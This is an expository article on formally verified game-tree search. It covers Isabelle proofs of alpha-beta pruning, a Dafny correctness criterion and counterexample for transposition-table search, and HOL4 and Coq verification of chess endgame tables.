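The one-function versions depend on a negation that satisfies the two laws given in the introduction, −(−x) = x and −min(x, y) = max(−x, −y). Nipkow calls an ordered set with such a negation a De Morgan order. The corresponding lattices were already known as De Morgan algebras. Boolean algebras also require x and its complement together to give the greatest value. Numbers satisfy the two laws but not this requirement, since max(3, −3) is 3 and not ∞.

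Java's integers break the second law. If L is the lowest Java integer, then −L = L, so −min(L, 0) is L, while max(−L, −0) is 0. The overflow bug in the introduction is an example of this. To apply the Isabelle theorem to Java's integers, a programmer would first have to prove both laws for them, and the attempt would expose the problem.

Nipkow also states the sign convention that the Why3 module leaves to its users. He defines a function that negates every leaf at which the minimiser is to move, and proves that plain minimax on the original tree gives the same value as negamax on the converted tree.

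### A famous program that prunes too little

In his 1989 article *Why Functional Programming Matters*, John Hughes argues that certain features of programming languages, including lazy evaluation, make it easier to build programs from separate parts. Under lazy evaluation, the computer calculates an item only when another part of the program needs it. Alpha-beta is the article's largest example. Starting from minimax, Hughes lets each node produce a list of numbers instead of a single value. At a maximising node, his program stores the best value so far and reads the next move's list until it finds a number no larger than that value. It then drops the move, so the computer never calculates the rest of the list.

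This program compares a move only with earlier moves at the same node. It doesn't hand the best value down to deeper levels, so it finds shallow cutoffs and misses deep ones. The following tree shows the difference:

```
root (max)
├── leaf 3
└── B (min)
    └── C (max)
        └── D (min)
            ├── leaf 2
            └── T (a large subtree)
```

Alpha-beta passes the bound 3 from the root down to D. After evaluating the leaf worth 2, it skips T because D is worth at most 2. D is the first move at C, so Hughes's program has nothing to compare it with and starts searching T. Both programs return 3 at the root.

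Nipkow came across the article while working on the formalisation. Hughes's program looked simpler than alpha-beta, and Nipkow suspected that it might not prune enough. He contacted Hughes, who compared the search spaces of the two programs with QuickCheck, a random-testing tool he had written with Koen Claessen. The tests confirmed the suspicion, 35 years after the article appeared. According to a comment in the Isabelle source of *Theory Alpha_Beta_Overview*, Hughes had been unaware of the problem. The comment describes the program's values as "(probably) correct", and the Isabelle files contain no proof about the program.

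Nipkow (2024) calls the implementation "flawed" in the abstract of a talk at Cambridge but "suboptimal" in his conference paper. The milder word seems fairer, since nobody has reported a wrong value. The mistake is old. In their 1975 paper, Knuth and Moore give the shallow version as a separate function and remark that many people, including Knuth, had confused it with full alpha-beta.

A person made the discovery by comparing two programs, and no proof had failed. An attempt to prove that Hughes's program returns the minimax value would presumably have succeeded. Fishburn's relation would not have led to the discovery either, because it too concerns only the result.

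### Proving what a search visits

A theorem about pruning must refer to the nodes the search visits, so Nipkow wrote a second function for each variant. This function follows the same steps as the search but returns the part of the tree it has examined. For a node with leaves 1, 2, 10 and 12 and the window (3, 9), it returns a node with leaves 1, 2 and 10.

He then proved that the functions for fail-hard and fail-soft return the same tree whenever a < b, which confirms Fishburn's other claim. The two variants can return different numbers for the same move, but the proof uses the theorem about their closeness, by which the numbers can differ only if both lie on the same side of the window. If both are too low, neither raises the lower bound, and if both are too high, both cause a cutoff. So the two searches continue with the same window or stop at the same move.

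Nipkow also proved that, for any tree and any window, narrowing the window never makes the search visit more of the tree. In an example from the Isabelle files, a maximising node has leaves worth 1 and 0. With the window (0, 1), the search stops after the first leaf, and with (0, 2) it examines both.

A similar theorem could have ruled out Hughes's program. It would state that the program visits no node that alpha-beta skips, which is false for the tree with the subtree T. Random testing suited this case because a single tree is enough to show that two programs search differently. Nipkow needed a proof to show that fail-hard and fail-soft never search differently.

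Such a theorem also depends on a correct record of the visited nodes. For some variants, *Alpha-Beta Pruning* defines a function that returns both the value and the examined tree, and proves that the value matches that of the ordinary search. A reader still has to check that the function records every node the search examines. This would be harder for Hughes's program, because lazy evaluation determines which nodes the computer examines, and the order of the code doesn't show which ones they are.

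These theorems compare one search with another and do not bound the number of leaves visited. The Isabelle files also test alpha-beta on one example tree from Knuth and Moore, where it skips every subtree it should. They contain neither Knuth and Moore's leaf count for the best move order nor Judea Pearl's later result that alpha-beta is optimal for random game trees. Elsewhere in the textbook, Nipkow and his co-authors analyse running time by defining, for each function, a second function that counts its calls. Nipkow does not apply this method to alpha-beta.

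## Search with stored results, verified and refuted in Dafny

Nipkow's verified search with stored results follows every line it examines to the end of the game. A chess program has to stop earlier, and once it combines a transposition table with a depth limit, it is no longer obvious what a correct result is. Wesselink and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology proposed a definition in September 2025 and applied it to two versions of alpha-beta. They proved in Dafny that a version from Wikipedia meets the definition, and they found a counterexample to a similar version that Marsland published in 1986. They presented the work at the Dafny workshop in January 2026. They have verified more than fifteen variants of minimax and negamax, and the Wikipedia version was the most complex. To their knowledge, theirs is the first formal proof for a depth-limited alpha-beta search with a transposition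 table.

### Why the depth no longer fixes the value

A table entry for a position contains a value, the depth of the search that produced it, and a label marking the value as exact, a lower bound, or an upper bound. A program may use an entry if the earlier search was at least as deep as the one now required.

The following position P shows the difficulty. The evaluation function gives S a value of 0, but S has two moves, which lead to leaves worth 3 and 4.

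```
P (max)
├── Q (min)
│   └── S (max), evaluation 0
│       ├── leaf 3
│       └── leaf 4
└── R (min)
    ├── leaf 2
    └── leaf 1
```

Suppose a program searches P to a depth of two plies. With an empty table, it stops at S and uses the evaluation 0. Q is then worth 0, R is worth 1, and the program returns 1. If the table already contains the exact value 4 for S, from an earlier search that reached the leaves, the program uses that value and returns 4.

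So the same call can return 1 or 4, depending on what the program searched before. The 4 is the better answer, since it is the true value of P, and programmers use deeper results deliberately. A specification that required the minimax value at depth 2 would reject 4. Specifying a greater depth doesn't help, because the table may contain deep results for some positions at the depth limit and none for others. The deep results may also depend on still deeper ones.

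Wesselink and colleagues note that the labels on table entries are also often vague, because programmers rarely specify which game tree's value a "lower bound" applies to.

Such a program is also harder to test, because its result may differ from plain minimax at the same depth even if the program is correct. An editor on the talk page of Wikipedia's negamax article said that the code that labels the results was incorrect and that it led to different results from alpha-beta alone. That difference alone does not show a mistake.

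### A tree that explains the result

Wesselink and colleagues call a result correct if some tree explains it. This tree, the witness, must contain every position of the game tree down to the required depth. It may extend further in some places than in others, but only with positions from the game tree. For each position in the witness, either all its children are present or none are. A position without children in the witness counts as a leaf and gets its value from the evaluation function.

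For a search with a window, the result must satisfy Fishburn's relation with the value of the witness. If u is the position, d the depth and r the result, the condition is:

```
there is a witness w for u and d such that
    negamax(w) ≤ r ≤ α,        or
    α < negamax(w) = r < β,    or
    β ≤ r ≤ negamax(w)
```

At depth 2, P has exactly two witnesses. In one, S has no children and P is worth 1. In the other, S has both its leaves and P is worth 4. An exact result of 1 or 4 is therefore correct, and an exact result of 2 or 3 is an error.

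Without the condition on children, a witness could keep the leaf worth 3 and drop the one worth 4. A third tree would then make P worth 3, and a program that overlooked the best move at S would count as correct.

The criterion is still permissive. Every position at the depth limit that has moves can appear with or without its children, so k such positions give at least 2ᵏ witnesses. In a large tree, a faulty program might return a number that matches one of them by coincidence. The criterion also requires only that a suitable tree exist, not that the program examined it. A program that always returned the value of the complete game, even for a depth-2 search, would satisfy it.

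Table entries need a witness too. An entry for the position u with value t and depth k is valid if some witness w for u and k satisfies the condition for its label:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| exact | negamax(w) = t |
| lower bound | negamax(w) ≥ t |
| upper bound | negamax(w) ≤ t |

The search requires every table entry to be valid when it starts, and it must leave only valid entries behind. An empty table trivially meets the starting requirement.

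Each call on a child may add, replace or delete table entries, and the proof relies only on the validity of the entries present afterwards. Real tables have a fixed size, so new entries overwrite old ones, and the proof holds whichever rule a program uses to decide which entries to keep. If a useful entry disappears, the program has to search the position again and may get a different result, but that result will have its own witness.

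A table in the Dafny model uses the whole game tree below a position as its key, so collisions cannot occur, unlike in a real program, where two positions may share the same short hash code. The same chess position reached through different histories also counts as different nodes if the repetition rules lead to different continuations.

### The proof of the Wikipedia version

The program that Wesselink and colleagues verified uses a stored bound only if the bound ends the search immediately:

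```
search(u, α, β, d):
    α0 := α
    if the table has an entry t for u with t.depth ≥ d:
        if t is exact: return t.value
        if t is a lower bound and t.value ≥ β: return t.value
        if t is an upper bound and t.value ≤ α: return t.value
    if d = 0 or u has no children: return color(u) · eval(u)
    value := −∞
    for each child v of u:
        value := max(value, −search(v, −β, −α, d − 1))
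        α := max(α, value)
        if α ≥ β: leave the loop
    if value ≤ α0:      store (value, d, upper bound) for u
    else if value ≥ β:  store (value, d, lower bound) for u
    else:               store (value, d, exact) for u
    return value
```

The precondition now requires a valid table, in addition to α < β and alternating players. The postcondition requires a correct result and a valid table. A separate lemma gives the argument for each way the program can leave the function or the loop.

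If the program returns a stored value, the witness comes from the table entry. That witness contains every position down to the entry's depth, which is at least d, so it is also a witness for d. An exact entry gives an exact result. A stored lower bound of β or more satisfies the last line of the criterion, and a stored upper bound of α or less satisfies the first. If the program stops at the depth limit or at a leaf of the game, the witness is the single position u.

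The loop needs several invariants. After i children, they include the following:

```
every entry in the table is valid
α0 ≤ α < β
if value ≤ α0, then α = α0
if α0 < value < β, then α = value
if i > 0, some witness explains value for the first i children
```

In the last line, "explains" means that *value* satisfies Fishburn's relation with the largest −negamax(v) over the first i children v of the witness, for the window (α0, β).

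Suppose the loop has processed i children and has a witness w. By induction, the result of searching the next child has its own witness tree. The proof replaces the next child in w with this tree to get a witness for i + 1 children. The other children don't change, so a branch that used stored results can be much deeper than its neighbour. In the example, if Q's value came from a stored result for S and R's came from an ordinary search, the combined witness is three plies deep on Q's side and two on R's.

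We also need to check that *value* stays correct. If the result for the new move is α or less, it is only an upper bound on the move's worth. If *value* has already risen above α0, it equals α, so the new result does not change it. Otherwise, every result so far is an upper bound no greater than α0, and *value* becomes the largest of them. It is then an upper bound on the worth of the best move so far, as the first line of the criterion requires. If the new result lies between α and β, it is exact and becomes the new *value*. If it is β or more, the loop ends, even if some children remain unsearched.

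The witness must include those children too, because a node cannot have only some of its children. The proof adds them, cut off at the depth limit. They cannot lower the maximum, so the value of the whole witness is still at least the returned number. The witness can therefore contain positions the program never visited.

When the program stores its result, the same witness shows that the new entry is valid. The three labels correspond to the three lines of the criterion.

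The search takes 18 lines of pseudocode, and its verification takes about 850 lines of Dafny, mostly specifications and lemmas. Dafny checks the whole proof in about four seconds, but the proof took much more work to develop. Wesselink and colleagues report that the time-outs and memory problems mentioned in the introduction arose especially with claims containing "there exists" or "for all". The criterion begins with "there exists a witness", and the witness is a tree, which Dafny's prover, Z3, is poor at constructing. The program also keeps "ghost" copies of α and *value* from before each recursive call, so that the lemmas can compare the old state with the new one.

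### Using a stored bound to narrow the window

Marsland's version does more with a stored bound. If the bound does not end the search, the program uses it to make the window smaller:

```
    if t is exact: return t.value
    if t is a lower bound: α := max(α, t.value)
    if t is an upper bound: β := min(β, t.value)
    if α ≥ β: return t.value
```

If an earlier search has shown that a position is worth at least 3, there seems to be no point in distinguishing between values below 3. A smaller window allows more cutoffs. Marsland names three uses of a table entry, starting with narrowing the window. The other two are trying the stored best move first and recognising a position the program has already searched completely. He did not measure how much time narrowing the window saves by itself.

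Programmers copied the idea. In the forum thread *Transposition table bug*, bob quotes a programmer who described his own program as "essentially a clone" of Marsland's recipe. An older version of the Wikipedia article, reproduced by Ris on Stack Overflow in *transposition table based cutoff why not use betaorig*, narrowed the window in the same way. The article had changed by the time Wesselink and colleagues consulted it in June 2025. The cautious alternative is also old. The lecture notes in UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* tell students to return a stored bound if it is good enough to prune at once and otherwise to search the position again.

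Nipkow's theorem that such narrowing is sound concerns two searches of the same tree, and it is easy to see why that matters. Let the stored lower bound be L and let the search with the narrowed window return r, with r ≤ L. Fishburn's relation shows that the true value is at most r, and the stored bound shows that it is at least L:

```
true value ≤ r ≤ L ≤ true value
```

All four numbers must therefore be equal, so the caller may treat the result as exact even though the narrowed search could only show that it was an upper bound.

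With a depth limit, the "true value" on the left is the value of the tree the program has just searched, while the one on the right is the value of the possibly deeper tree whose search produced the stored bound. If these values differ, r can lie strictly between them.

Ris used the reverse of this chain for upper bounds. Ris asked whether the program could compare its result with the original beta instead of the narrowed one before storing the result. Ris reasoned that if the result reached the narrowed beta, the position's value was at least the narrowed beta by the new search and at most the narrowed beta by the stored bound, so it had to equal the narrowed beta. This reasoning is correct for a single tree. No one answered the question.

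### The counterexample

Wesselink and colleagues first tried and failed to verify Marsland's version, leaving out its special handling of the best move. They then constructed a counterexample by hand. It is a search to depth 6 with the window (0, 5), which reaches the same position twice at different depths. The following tree, built around P, produces the same calls with the same results:

```
root (max)
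├── A (min)
│   ├── leaf 2
│   ├── P
│   └── leaf 0
└── B (min)
    └── C (max)
        └── D (min)
            └── P
```

In chess, the players might reach P after one move each, or after two moves each if they take a detour. The program first reaches P with four plies left to search, and later reaches it again with two left. The table starts empty, and the program deletes nothing from it. All values below are from the maximiser's point of view.

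The program begins with A. The leaf worth 2 shows that the minimiser can limit A to at most 2, so the program searches P with the window (0, 2). It looks at Q, then at S, and finds the leaf worth 3. This is above the upper bound of 2, so the program skips the leaf worth 4 and returns 3 for P without looking at R. It stores "at least 3, depth 4" for P. The entry is valid because P is worth 4 in the full tree. The minimiser then finds the leaf worth 0 at A, so A is worth 0 and the lower bound at the root is still 0.

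The program goes through B, C and D and reaches P again, with the window (0, 5). The stored bound of 3 comes from a deep enough search, so the program narrows the window to (3, 5). This time S is at the depth limit. The table contains a lower bound of 3 for S, but that isn't enough to end the search, so the program returns the evaluation 0. At R, it finds the leaf worth 2. The minimiser can therefore hold R below 3, so the program skips the leaf worth 1. It returns 2 for P.

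The search of P used the window (3, 5), in which a result of 2 means "at most 2". But the caller, at D, had requested the window (0, 5), in which 2 is an exact value. D therefore gets 2 as an exact value, and so do C, B and the root.

| Position | Depth | Window requested | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, by way of A | 4 | (0, 2) | 3 | lower bound |
| P, by way of D | 2 | (0, 5) | 2 | upper bound |
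| root | 6 | (0, 5) | 2 | exact |

No witness gives P the value 2 at depth 2. P is worth 1 if S has no children and 4 if S has both. The root has the same problem, because A is worth 0 and the root's value depends on P. The Wikipedia version returns 1 for the same tree. It doesn't narrow the window at P, so it looks at both leaves of R.

In general, the failure requires a result r with α0 < r ≤ α < β, where α0 is the original lower bound and α the narrowed one. The caller treats r as exact, although the search has established only that r is an upper bound. A stored upper bound can cause the corresponding failure at the other end of the window.

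The error also gets into the table, where the program stores an exact value of 2 for D. No witness for D supports this value. If the program later reaches D with three plies or fewer to search, it will return the 2 without searching further. The program does not store the 2 for P, because it keeps the deeper entry.

Marsland nearly identified the problem in 1986, when he warned in a pseudocode comment that updating the bounds "is not valid in a selective search", meaning a search that ignores some legal moves. Two selective searches of a position may examine different trees. Above the depth limit, the search in the counterexample ignores legal moves only through ordinary pruning, but the depth limit and the table are enough to make the trees differ.

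### The harmless differences

The two programs differ in three other ways, and Wesselink and colleagues found that each can be added to the Wikipedia version without making it incorrect.

Marsland's program leaves α unchanged in the loop and passes the larger of α and *value* to the next child, while the Wikipedia version raises α itself. The child receives the same window in either case. Marsland's program also never replaces a deep entry with a shallower one, which is harmless because the proof allows the table to keep or discard any valid entry.

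The remaining difference is that, to label a result, the Wikipedia version compares it with the original lower bound α0, while Marsland's program compares it with the current α. If a programmer changes the Wikipedia version to use the current α, the test for a lower bound must come before the test for an upper bound. Wesselink and colleagues remark that this requirement is hard to notice without a verifier.

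The loop raises α to *value* whenever *value* is larger, so after the loop *value* is never above α and the test "value ≤ α" always succeeds. Suppose the program searches S with the window (0, 2). It finds the leaf worth 3, raises α to 3 and stops. If it tests for an upper bound first, it stores "at most 3" for a position worth 4, and a later search with the window (3, 5) will return 3.

In the question *transpositional tables with alpha beta pruning*, joan capell proposed this change, calling the variable for the original alpha useless and suggesting a comparison with the current alpha instead. The proposed code also had the tests in the wrong order. The answerer compared several published versions and preferred the one that keeps the original alpha, but didn't mention that the proposed code would label every result an upper bound.

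With the tests in the right order, the changed program is correct but wasteful. It never labels the result of a loop as exact, because at least one of the lower-bound and upper-bound tests always succeeds. An exact value stored as an upper bound is still a valid entry, so the proof succeeds, but later searches can use it less often. The answer that joan capell received mentions a published version with this property.

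### A bug or too strict a criterion?

Wesselink and colleagues leave open whether the counterexample shows a fault in Marsland's program or a need for a different definition of correctness. They point out that the result is odd by ordinary minimax reasoning, because the program returns 2 even though the minimiser at R can choose between 2 and 1 and both leaves are within the search depth. No published reply seems to have settled the question.

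Programmers knew of this problem in practice. In the forum thread *TT Gotchas*, started by thevinenator, the engine author H.G. Muller warns against raising alpha to a stored lower bound, because a new search of the position may return less than that bound, even at the same depth. He considers the technique safe only if the program searches again with the original window whenever a result falls outside the narrowed one. In the example, 2 is below 3, so the program would search P again with the window (0, 5) and return 1. Muller adds that when two searches of supposedly equal quality disagree, the second is usually right, because it can use deep results that the first left in the table.

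Another remedy is to use an entry only if its depth exactly matches the required depth. Every stored value for P at depth 2 would then refer to the same tree, cut off two plies below P. The chain of inequalities would hold again, narrowing would be safe, and the specification could simply require the minimax value at depth d. However, the program could no longer use deeper results, which most chess programmers would consider a serious loss.

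There is also a case for relaxing the criterion. Instead of a single witness worth exactly r, it could require one witness worth at least r only if r is above α, and another worth at most r only if r is below β. For P, this allows every exact result from 1 to 4, including the 2 in the counterexample.

Marsland's program appears to meet this weaker criterion in general, provided that exact table entries are also allowed two witnesses. The proof by induction is much the same as before, except where the program narrows the window. Suppose a stored bound has raised the lower bound from α0 to L, and the search returns r. If r is greater than L, both witnesses come from the induction. If r lies between α0 and L, the induction gives a witness worth at most r, and the table entry gives one worth at least L, and therefore at least r. Stored upper bounds work in the same way. This is an argument on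 paper, and checking it in Dafny might expose a gap.

The weaker criterion is useful for judging the choice of a move. Suppose the program prefers a move with result 2 to another with result 0. Then one witness makes the first move worth at least 2, and another makes the second worth at most 0. These witnesses concern different branches, so they can be combined into one tree in which the preference is right. The program may therefore report a number that no single tree produces, but some permissible mixture of search depths supports the move it chooses. The counterexample looks like a minor defect for a program that only has to choose moves. It is more serious for one that reports its values to a user as exact, or stores them for other programs.

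The defect also affects fewer positions than one might expect from the pseudocode. Marsland notes that many chess programs of his time already used minimal windows such as (2, 3), which contain no whole number between their bounds. A program uses such a window to test whether a move is better than the best one so far, without finding its exact value. A stored lower bound changes nothing if it is 2 or less and ends the search if it is 3 or more. Upper bounds work similarly, so the two versions use the table identically in these windows. They can differ only in the wider windows that a program needs for its main line of play and for repeated searches.

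Minimal windows cause a different problem for the original criterion. Wesselink and colleagues name MTD(f) as one of the algorithms they would like to formalise next. It starts from a guess and finds a position's value through a series of minimal-window searches, each of which raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound. It stops when the bounds meet or cross.

Suppose MTD(f) uses the verified Wikipedia version to search P to depth 2, starting from the guess 3, and the table contains the exact value 4 for S. The first search has the window (2, 3) and returns 4, so P is worth at least 4. The next search has the window (4, 5). If another entry has overwritten the one for S by then, the program uses the evaluation of S, which is 0. At R, it stops after the leaf worth 2 and returns 2 for P. The upper bound is now 2, below the lower bound of 4, so MTD(f) stops and returns 2.

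Both searches meet the witness criterion, and the Dafny model explicitly allows the change in the table between them. But the final answer is again 2, for which P has no witness. A proof of MTD(f) would therefore need either a weaker criterion or an extra assumption about which entries the table keeps.

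## Chess endgame tables proved from the rules of chess

The proofs described so far take the rules of the game as given. In 2005 Joe Hurd, then at Oxford, included the rules of chess in the specification. He built endgame tables in the proof assistant HOL4 and proved that they follow from those rules. An endgame table lists the outcome of every position with a given set of pieces, and often the number of moves to mate. When few pieces remain, a program can find the true value of every position without a depth limit or an evaluation function.

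Tables for all positions with up to five pieces already existed. Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* quotes a description of how their makers checked them. Nalimov, one of the makers, ran a consistency test on every finished table. His tables also contained the same number of mutual zugzwangs (positions in which neither player wants to move) as those of another programmer, Wirth. That is good evidence, but two programs can contain the same mistake about the rules, so Hurd wanted to compare the tables with the rules themselves.

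### Working backwards from checkmate

The construction starts from the positions in which White has already won and works backwards, one move at a time. Let B(n) be the positions with Black to move in which White can force mate within n moves, and let W(n) be the positions with White to move from which one White move leads to B(n). Hurd's definitions amount to this:

```
B(0)     = positions where Black is in checkmate
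W(n)     = positions where some White move leads to B(n)
B(n + 1) = B(n), together with the positions where Black has a move
           and every Black move leads to W(n)
```

Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook, and Black has only a king, on a8. If the rook is on h8 and Black is to move, Black is in checkmate, so the position is in B(0). If the rook is on h1 and White is to move, the rook mates on h8, so the position is in W(0). If the rook is on h1 and Black is to move, the black king can go only to b8, after which the rook mates on h8, so the position is in B(1).

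If the black king starts on b8 instead, it can move only to a8 or c8. Moving to a8 allows mate at once, but from c8 the king can escape the rook's check by going to d7. The position is therefore not in B(1), although White wins it later.

White needs only one good move, because White chooses which one to play. Black will escape if possible, so White can be sure of winning only if every reply loses. "Some" and "every" replace max and min in minimax. Hurd presented the numerical version in a lecture, *Formally Verified Endgame Tables* (2013), under the name Joe Leslie-Hurd. When White is to move, the distance to mate is one more than the smallest distance among the next positions. When Black is to move, it is the largest distance among them.

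The condition that Black has a move excludes stalemate. With the black king on a8 and a white queen on b6, Black is not in check but cannot move. The claim that every Black move leads to W(n) is then trivially true, so without the condition this drawn position would count as a win for White. The pseudocode in the lecture does not specify what to do in a stalemate, because it takes the maximum over the next positions unless Black is in checkmate, and a stalemate has no next positions. A programmer who set the maximum of no numbers to zero would record every stalemate as a mate.

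Hurd's model has no repetition rule, so play can go on forever. He calls a position won only if it belongs to one of these sets for some finite n. A position in which Black can keep the game going forever belongs to none of them, so it correctly counts as not won.

### The laws of chess as definitions

FIDE, the world chess federation, publishes the laws of chess in numbered articles. Hurd prints many of them next to his definitions so that readers can compare the two. For the rook and the knight, with a and b as squares, they are:

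| FIDE's article | Hurd's definition, in simplified notation |
|---|---|
| 3.3: the rook "may move to any square along the file or the rank" | a and b are on the same file or the same rank, and a ≠ b |
| 3.6: the knight may move to one of the nearest squares "not on the same rank, file or diagonal" | a and b are 1 file and 2 ranks apart, or 2 files and 1 rank apart |

The first definition follows the article closely but lets the rook jump over other pieces. Article 3.5 forbids this, so Hurd adds a separate definition that requires every square between a and b to be empty.

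For the knight, Hurd replaced FIDE's geometric description with the L-shape from beginners' books. An even shorter formula would require the set of file and rank distances to equal {1, 2}. He rejected it because a reader would need a moment's thought to see that it is correct.

A definition must also state things that are obvious on a real chessboard. Hurd represents a square as a pair of natural numbers, which have no upper limit, so he had to require that all the pieces stand on the board. Without this requirement, he would have formalised chess on an infinite board.

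He left out pawns and castling, so the model has no promotion and no en passant capture. It also omits the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This omission matters little in these endgames because the longest win takes 40 moves, so the rule could interfere only if the players had already used some of the fifty moves before reaching the position.

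A person has to judge whether definitions like these describe chess, but some tests are possible. Hurd proved in HOL4 that a player with only a king can never give checkmate. A reader can also check the smallest entry in his results by hand. Two kings can stand on different squares in 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways, and they are adjacent in 420 of these. The remaining 3,612 positions are legal, which matches Hurd's figure.

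The published text nevertheless contains small errors. Hurd's English explanation of B(n + 1) refers to every move by White, although the formula correctly refers to Black's moves. In the appendix, the definition of a move requires legal positions "and" a change of turn "and" a simple move "or" a capture, without brackets. Under the usual convention that "and" binds more tightly than "or", captures would be exempt from the first two requirements. The brackets were presumably in the file that HOL4 checked, since Hurd's general theory of games allows moves only between legal positions. But HOL4 can't check the printed article, which is what most people will read to find out what Hurd proved.

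### From squares to bits

The readable definitions are awkward to compute with. They describe a position by whose turn it is and what, if anything, stands on each square. For the calculation, Hurd defined a second version in which a position is a list of pieces with their squares. He rewrote the rules for this version and proved that the two sets of rules agree. A misplaced bracket in one version would make that proof fail unless the other contained a matching error. The proof would not expose a rule that Hurd had misunderstood in the same way both times.

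The second version encodes a square in six bits, three for the file and three for the rank. Once the pieces and the side to move are fixed, a four-piece position takes 24 bits, and a set of positions is a set of 24-bit strings. A single endgame can have more than ten million winning positions, which is too many to list in a theorem.

Hurd stored the sets as binary decision diagrams, which test one bit at a time and branch on the result until they reach "yes" or "no". Identical parts of a diagram occur only once, so a huge set with a simple pattern can have a small diagram.

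The size of the diagram also depends on the order in which it tests the bits. For example, the set of positions in which two pieces stand on the same file needs only nine branching nodes if the diagram tests the first bit of both files, then the second, then the third, because it only has to track whether the files have matched so far. It needs 21 if the diagram tests all three bits of the first piece's file before those of the second, because it then has to distinguish all eight files.

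Hurd measured this effect on king and rook against king and rook:

| Order of the bits | Time in seconds | Nodes created |
|---|---|---|
| one square after another | 1,514 | 165,847,971 |
| squares interleaved | 543 | 16,413,512 |
| squares interleaved, and file with rank | 835 | 84,019,830 |

The second order is probably best because the rules of chess compare files with files and ranks with ranks.

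HOL4 operates on whole diagrams instead of looping over positions. To find W(n), it combines the diagram for White's moves with the one for B(n) and computes the positions for which a suitable next position exists. For B(n + 1), the same step uses "for all" instead of "there exists". Hurd's poster *Verification of Endgame Databases* describes the method as a tailored form of symbolic model checking, a technique that hardware designers use to examine all the states of a circuit.

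### The results

Hurd solved every endgame without pawns and with at most four pieces, including the kings. The whole calculation took 18,540 seconds, a little over five hours, on a Pentium 4 with one gigabyte of memory. HOL4 executed 82,713,188 basic inference steps. These are some of the results:

| White | Black | Longest win, White to move | Share won | Longest win, Black to move | Share won |
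|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, rook | king | 16 | all | 16 | 90% |
| king, queen, rook | king | 6 | all | 16 | 99% |
| king, bishop, knight | king | 33 | almost all | 33 | 82% |
| king, rook | king, bishop | 29 | 35% | 29 | 3% |
| king, queen | king, rook | 35 | 99% | 35 | 66% |
| king, rook | king, knight | 40 | 48% | 40 | 11% |

For king and rook against king with Black to move, the theorem states that if White can win at all, White can force mate within 16 moves. The condition is needed because Black may be able to take the rook. A second theorem gives a position in which 15 moves are not enough, with the white king on a1, the rook on f7 and the black king on d7. Together, the theorems prove that 16 is the exact maximum.

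A user can also ask about a single position and get a theorem as the answer. In the lecture, Leslie-Hurd shows an ending with king and rook against king and bishop in which only one White move wins. HOL4 uses the table to derive a theorem that White can force mate within 28 moves after that move.

White cannot force mate with two knights from most positions, but Hurd's tables include 1,232 positions in which White can mate immediately. Other programmers had built a table on the assumption that White could never win this endgame.

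For all the endgames together, the diagrams for the winning positions need about 6 nodes per 100 positions. Queen against rook is much less regular and needs 52 per 100 with White to move. These ratios overstate the storage saved, because each node holds a bit number and two links, while an ordinary table holds only a small number for each position.

### Why six rounds were not enough

A program that builds the sets round by round needs a stopping condition. If B(7) equals B(6), then W(7) equals W(6), so B(8) equals B(7), and so on for every later round. It seems safe to stop after the first round that adds nothing.

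This argument assumes that each set depends only on earlier sets for the same pieces. With king, queen and rook against king, however, Black may be able to capture the queen, leaving king and rook against king, where White can need 16 moves. The sets for that smaller endgame keep growing until round 16, so the sets for the larger endgame could stop growing for a while and then resume.

With White to move, the sets stopped changing after six moves. Hurd could not yet prove that they were final, because the proof also required the sets for every endgame reachable by a capture to be final. He had to continue to 16 moves, where this condition held. He then proved that the set after 16 moves was the same as the set after six, which allowed him to prove the theorem with a bound of six.

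The extra rounds added nothing with White to move. With Black to move, however, the maximum in the table is 16, because Black may begin by taking the queen. A program that stopped both sets after six rounds would have missed some of these wins and reported them as draws.

According to Hurd, programs that list positions one by one don't have this problem, because they look up the finished distance for the smaller endgame and can enter a 16 straight away. So the proof prevented an error that Hurd's method had made possible. He could probably also have found the rule about captures by testing, but only if he had suspected that something was missing.

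### What has to be trusted

The script that builds the tables is outside HOL4's kernel, so a mistake in the script can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem. The decision diagrams are an exception because the existing BuDDy library calculates them and HOL4 accepts the results without checking them.

Mike Gordon, who led the development of the HOL provers, devised the rules that connect diagrams to formulas. If a diagram represents one formula, and HOL4 proves that formula equivalent to another, the diagram also represents the second. A theorem can therefore link a diagram over 24 bits to Hurd's readable definition of chess. If BuDDy dropped a position, the theorem would contain the error.

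Hurd marks every theorem that relies on the BDD library with "HOL+BDD", while his theorem about the lone king is marked only "HOL". The library played a large part in the results, creating 882,827,905 nodes, more than ten for every inference step in the kernel. The trusted base also includes the definitions of chess, Gordon's rules, the kernel, the ML system that runs HOL4, and the computer.

Hurd could instead have exported the problem to a separate model checker, but this would have required a translation that could itself contain errors. According to the slides of Hurd's talk of the same title, avoiding the translation reduces speed by about 30 per cent, as measured on a similar tool.

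### Proving the generator once

Hurd's method produces a new proof for each table. The alternative is to prove that the program generating the tables is correct, then run it. A programmer who publishes as emarzion did this in the proof assistant Coq and described the work in *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023).

The generator works for any game that its user describes in the required form. The description includes the possible positions, the legal moves, whose turn it is and when the game is over. For each position, it must also list the positions that could have led to it, because the generator steps backwards from the wins it has just found. The user must prove that these lists are complete and correct, that the players alternate, and that the game is over exactly when no moves remain.

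In each round, the generator finds the positions one move before the newest ones and skips any it has already recorded. It records a position at once if the winner is to move, but if the loser is to move, it first checks that every move leads to a recorded win. The proof uses a loop invariant, which includes the conditions that all entries so far are correct and that no shorter win is missing.

Four theorems describe the finished table:

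- If the table gives a winner and a number n, that player can force a win in n moves and no faster.
- If a player can force a win in n moves and no faster, the table gives that player and n.
- If the table has no entry for a position, the position is a draw.
- If a position is a draw, the table has no entry for it.

The number n counts both players' moves, unlike in Hurd's tables. By emarzion's definition, the player to move in a drawn position has a move that keeps the draw, and the same is true after that move, possibly forever. The third theorem therefore guarantees that a player in a drawn position can hold the draw, not just that neither player has a win.

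The generator stores its entries in a map, a data structure that finds an entry by its key. In Coq, emarzion assumes, rather than proves, that this map behaves correctly. Coq then translates the generator into OCaml, where OCaml's own map replaces the assumed one. A simple list-based map satisfies the assumptions, which shows that they don't contradict each other but not that OCaml's map satisfies them. Users have to trust OCaml's map, the translation and the OCaml compiler.

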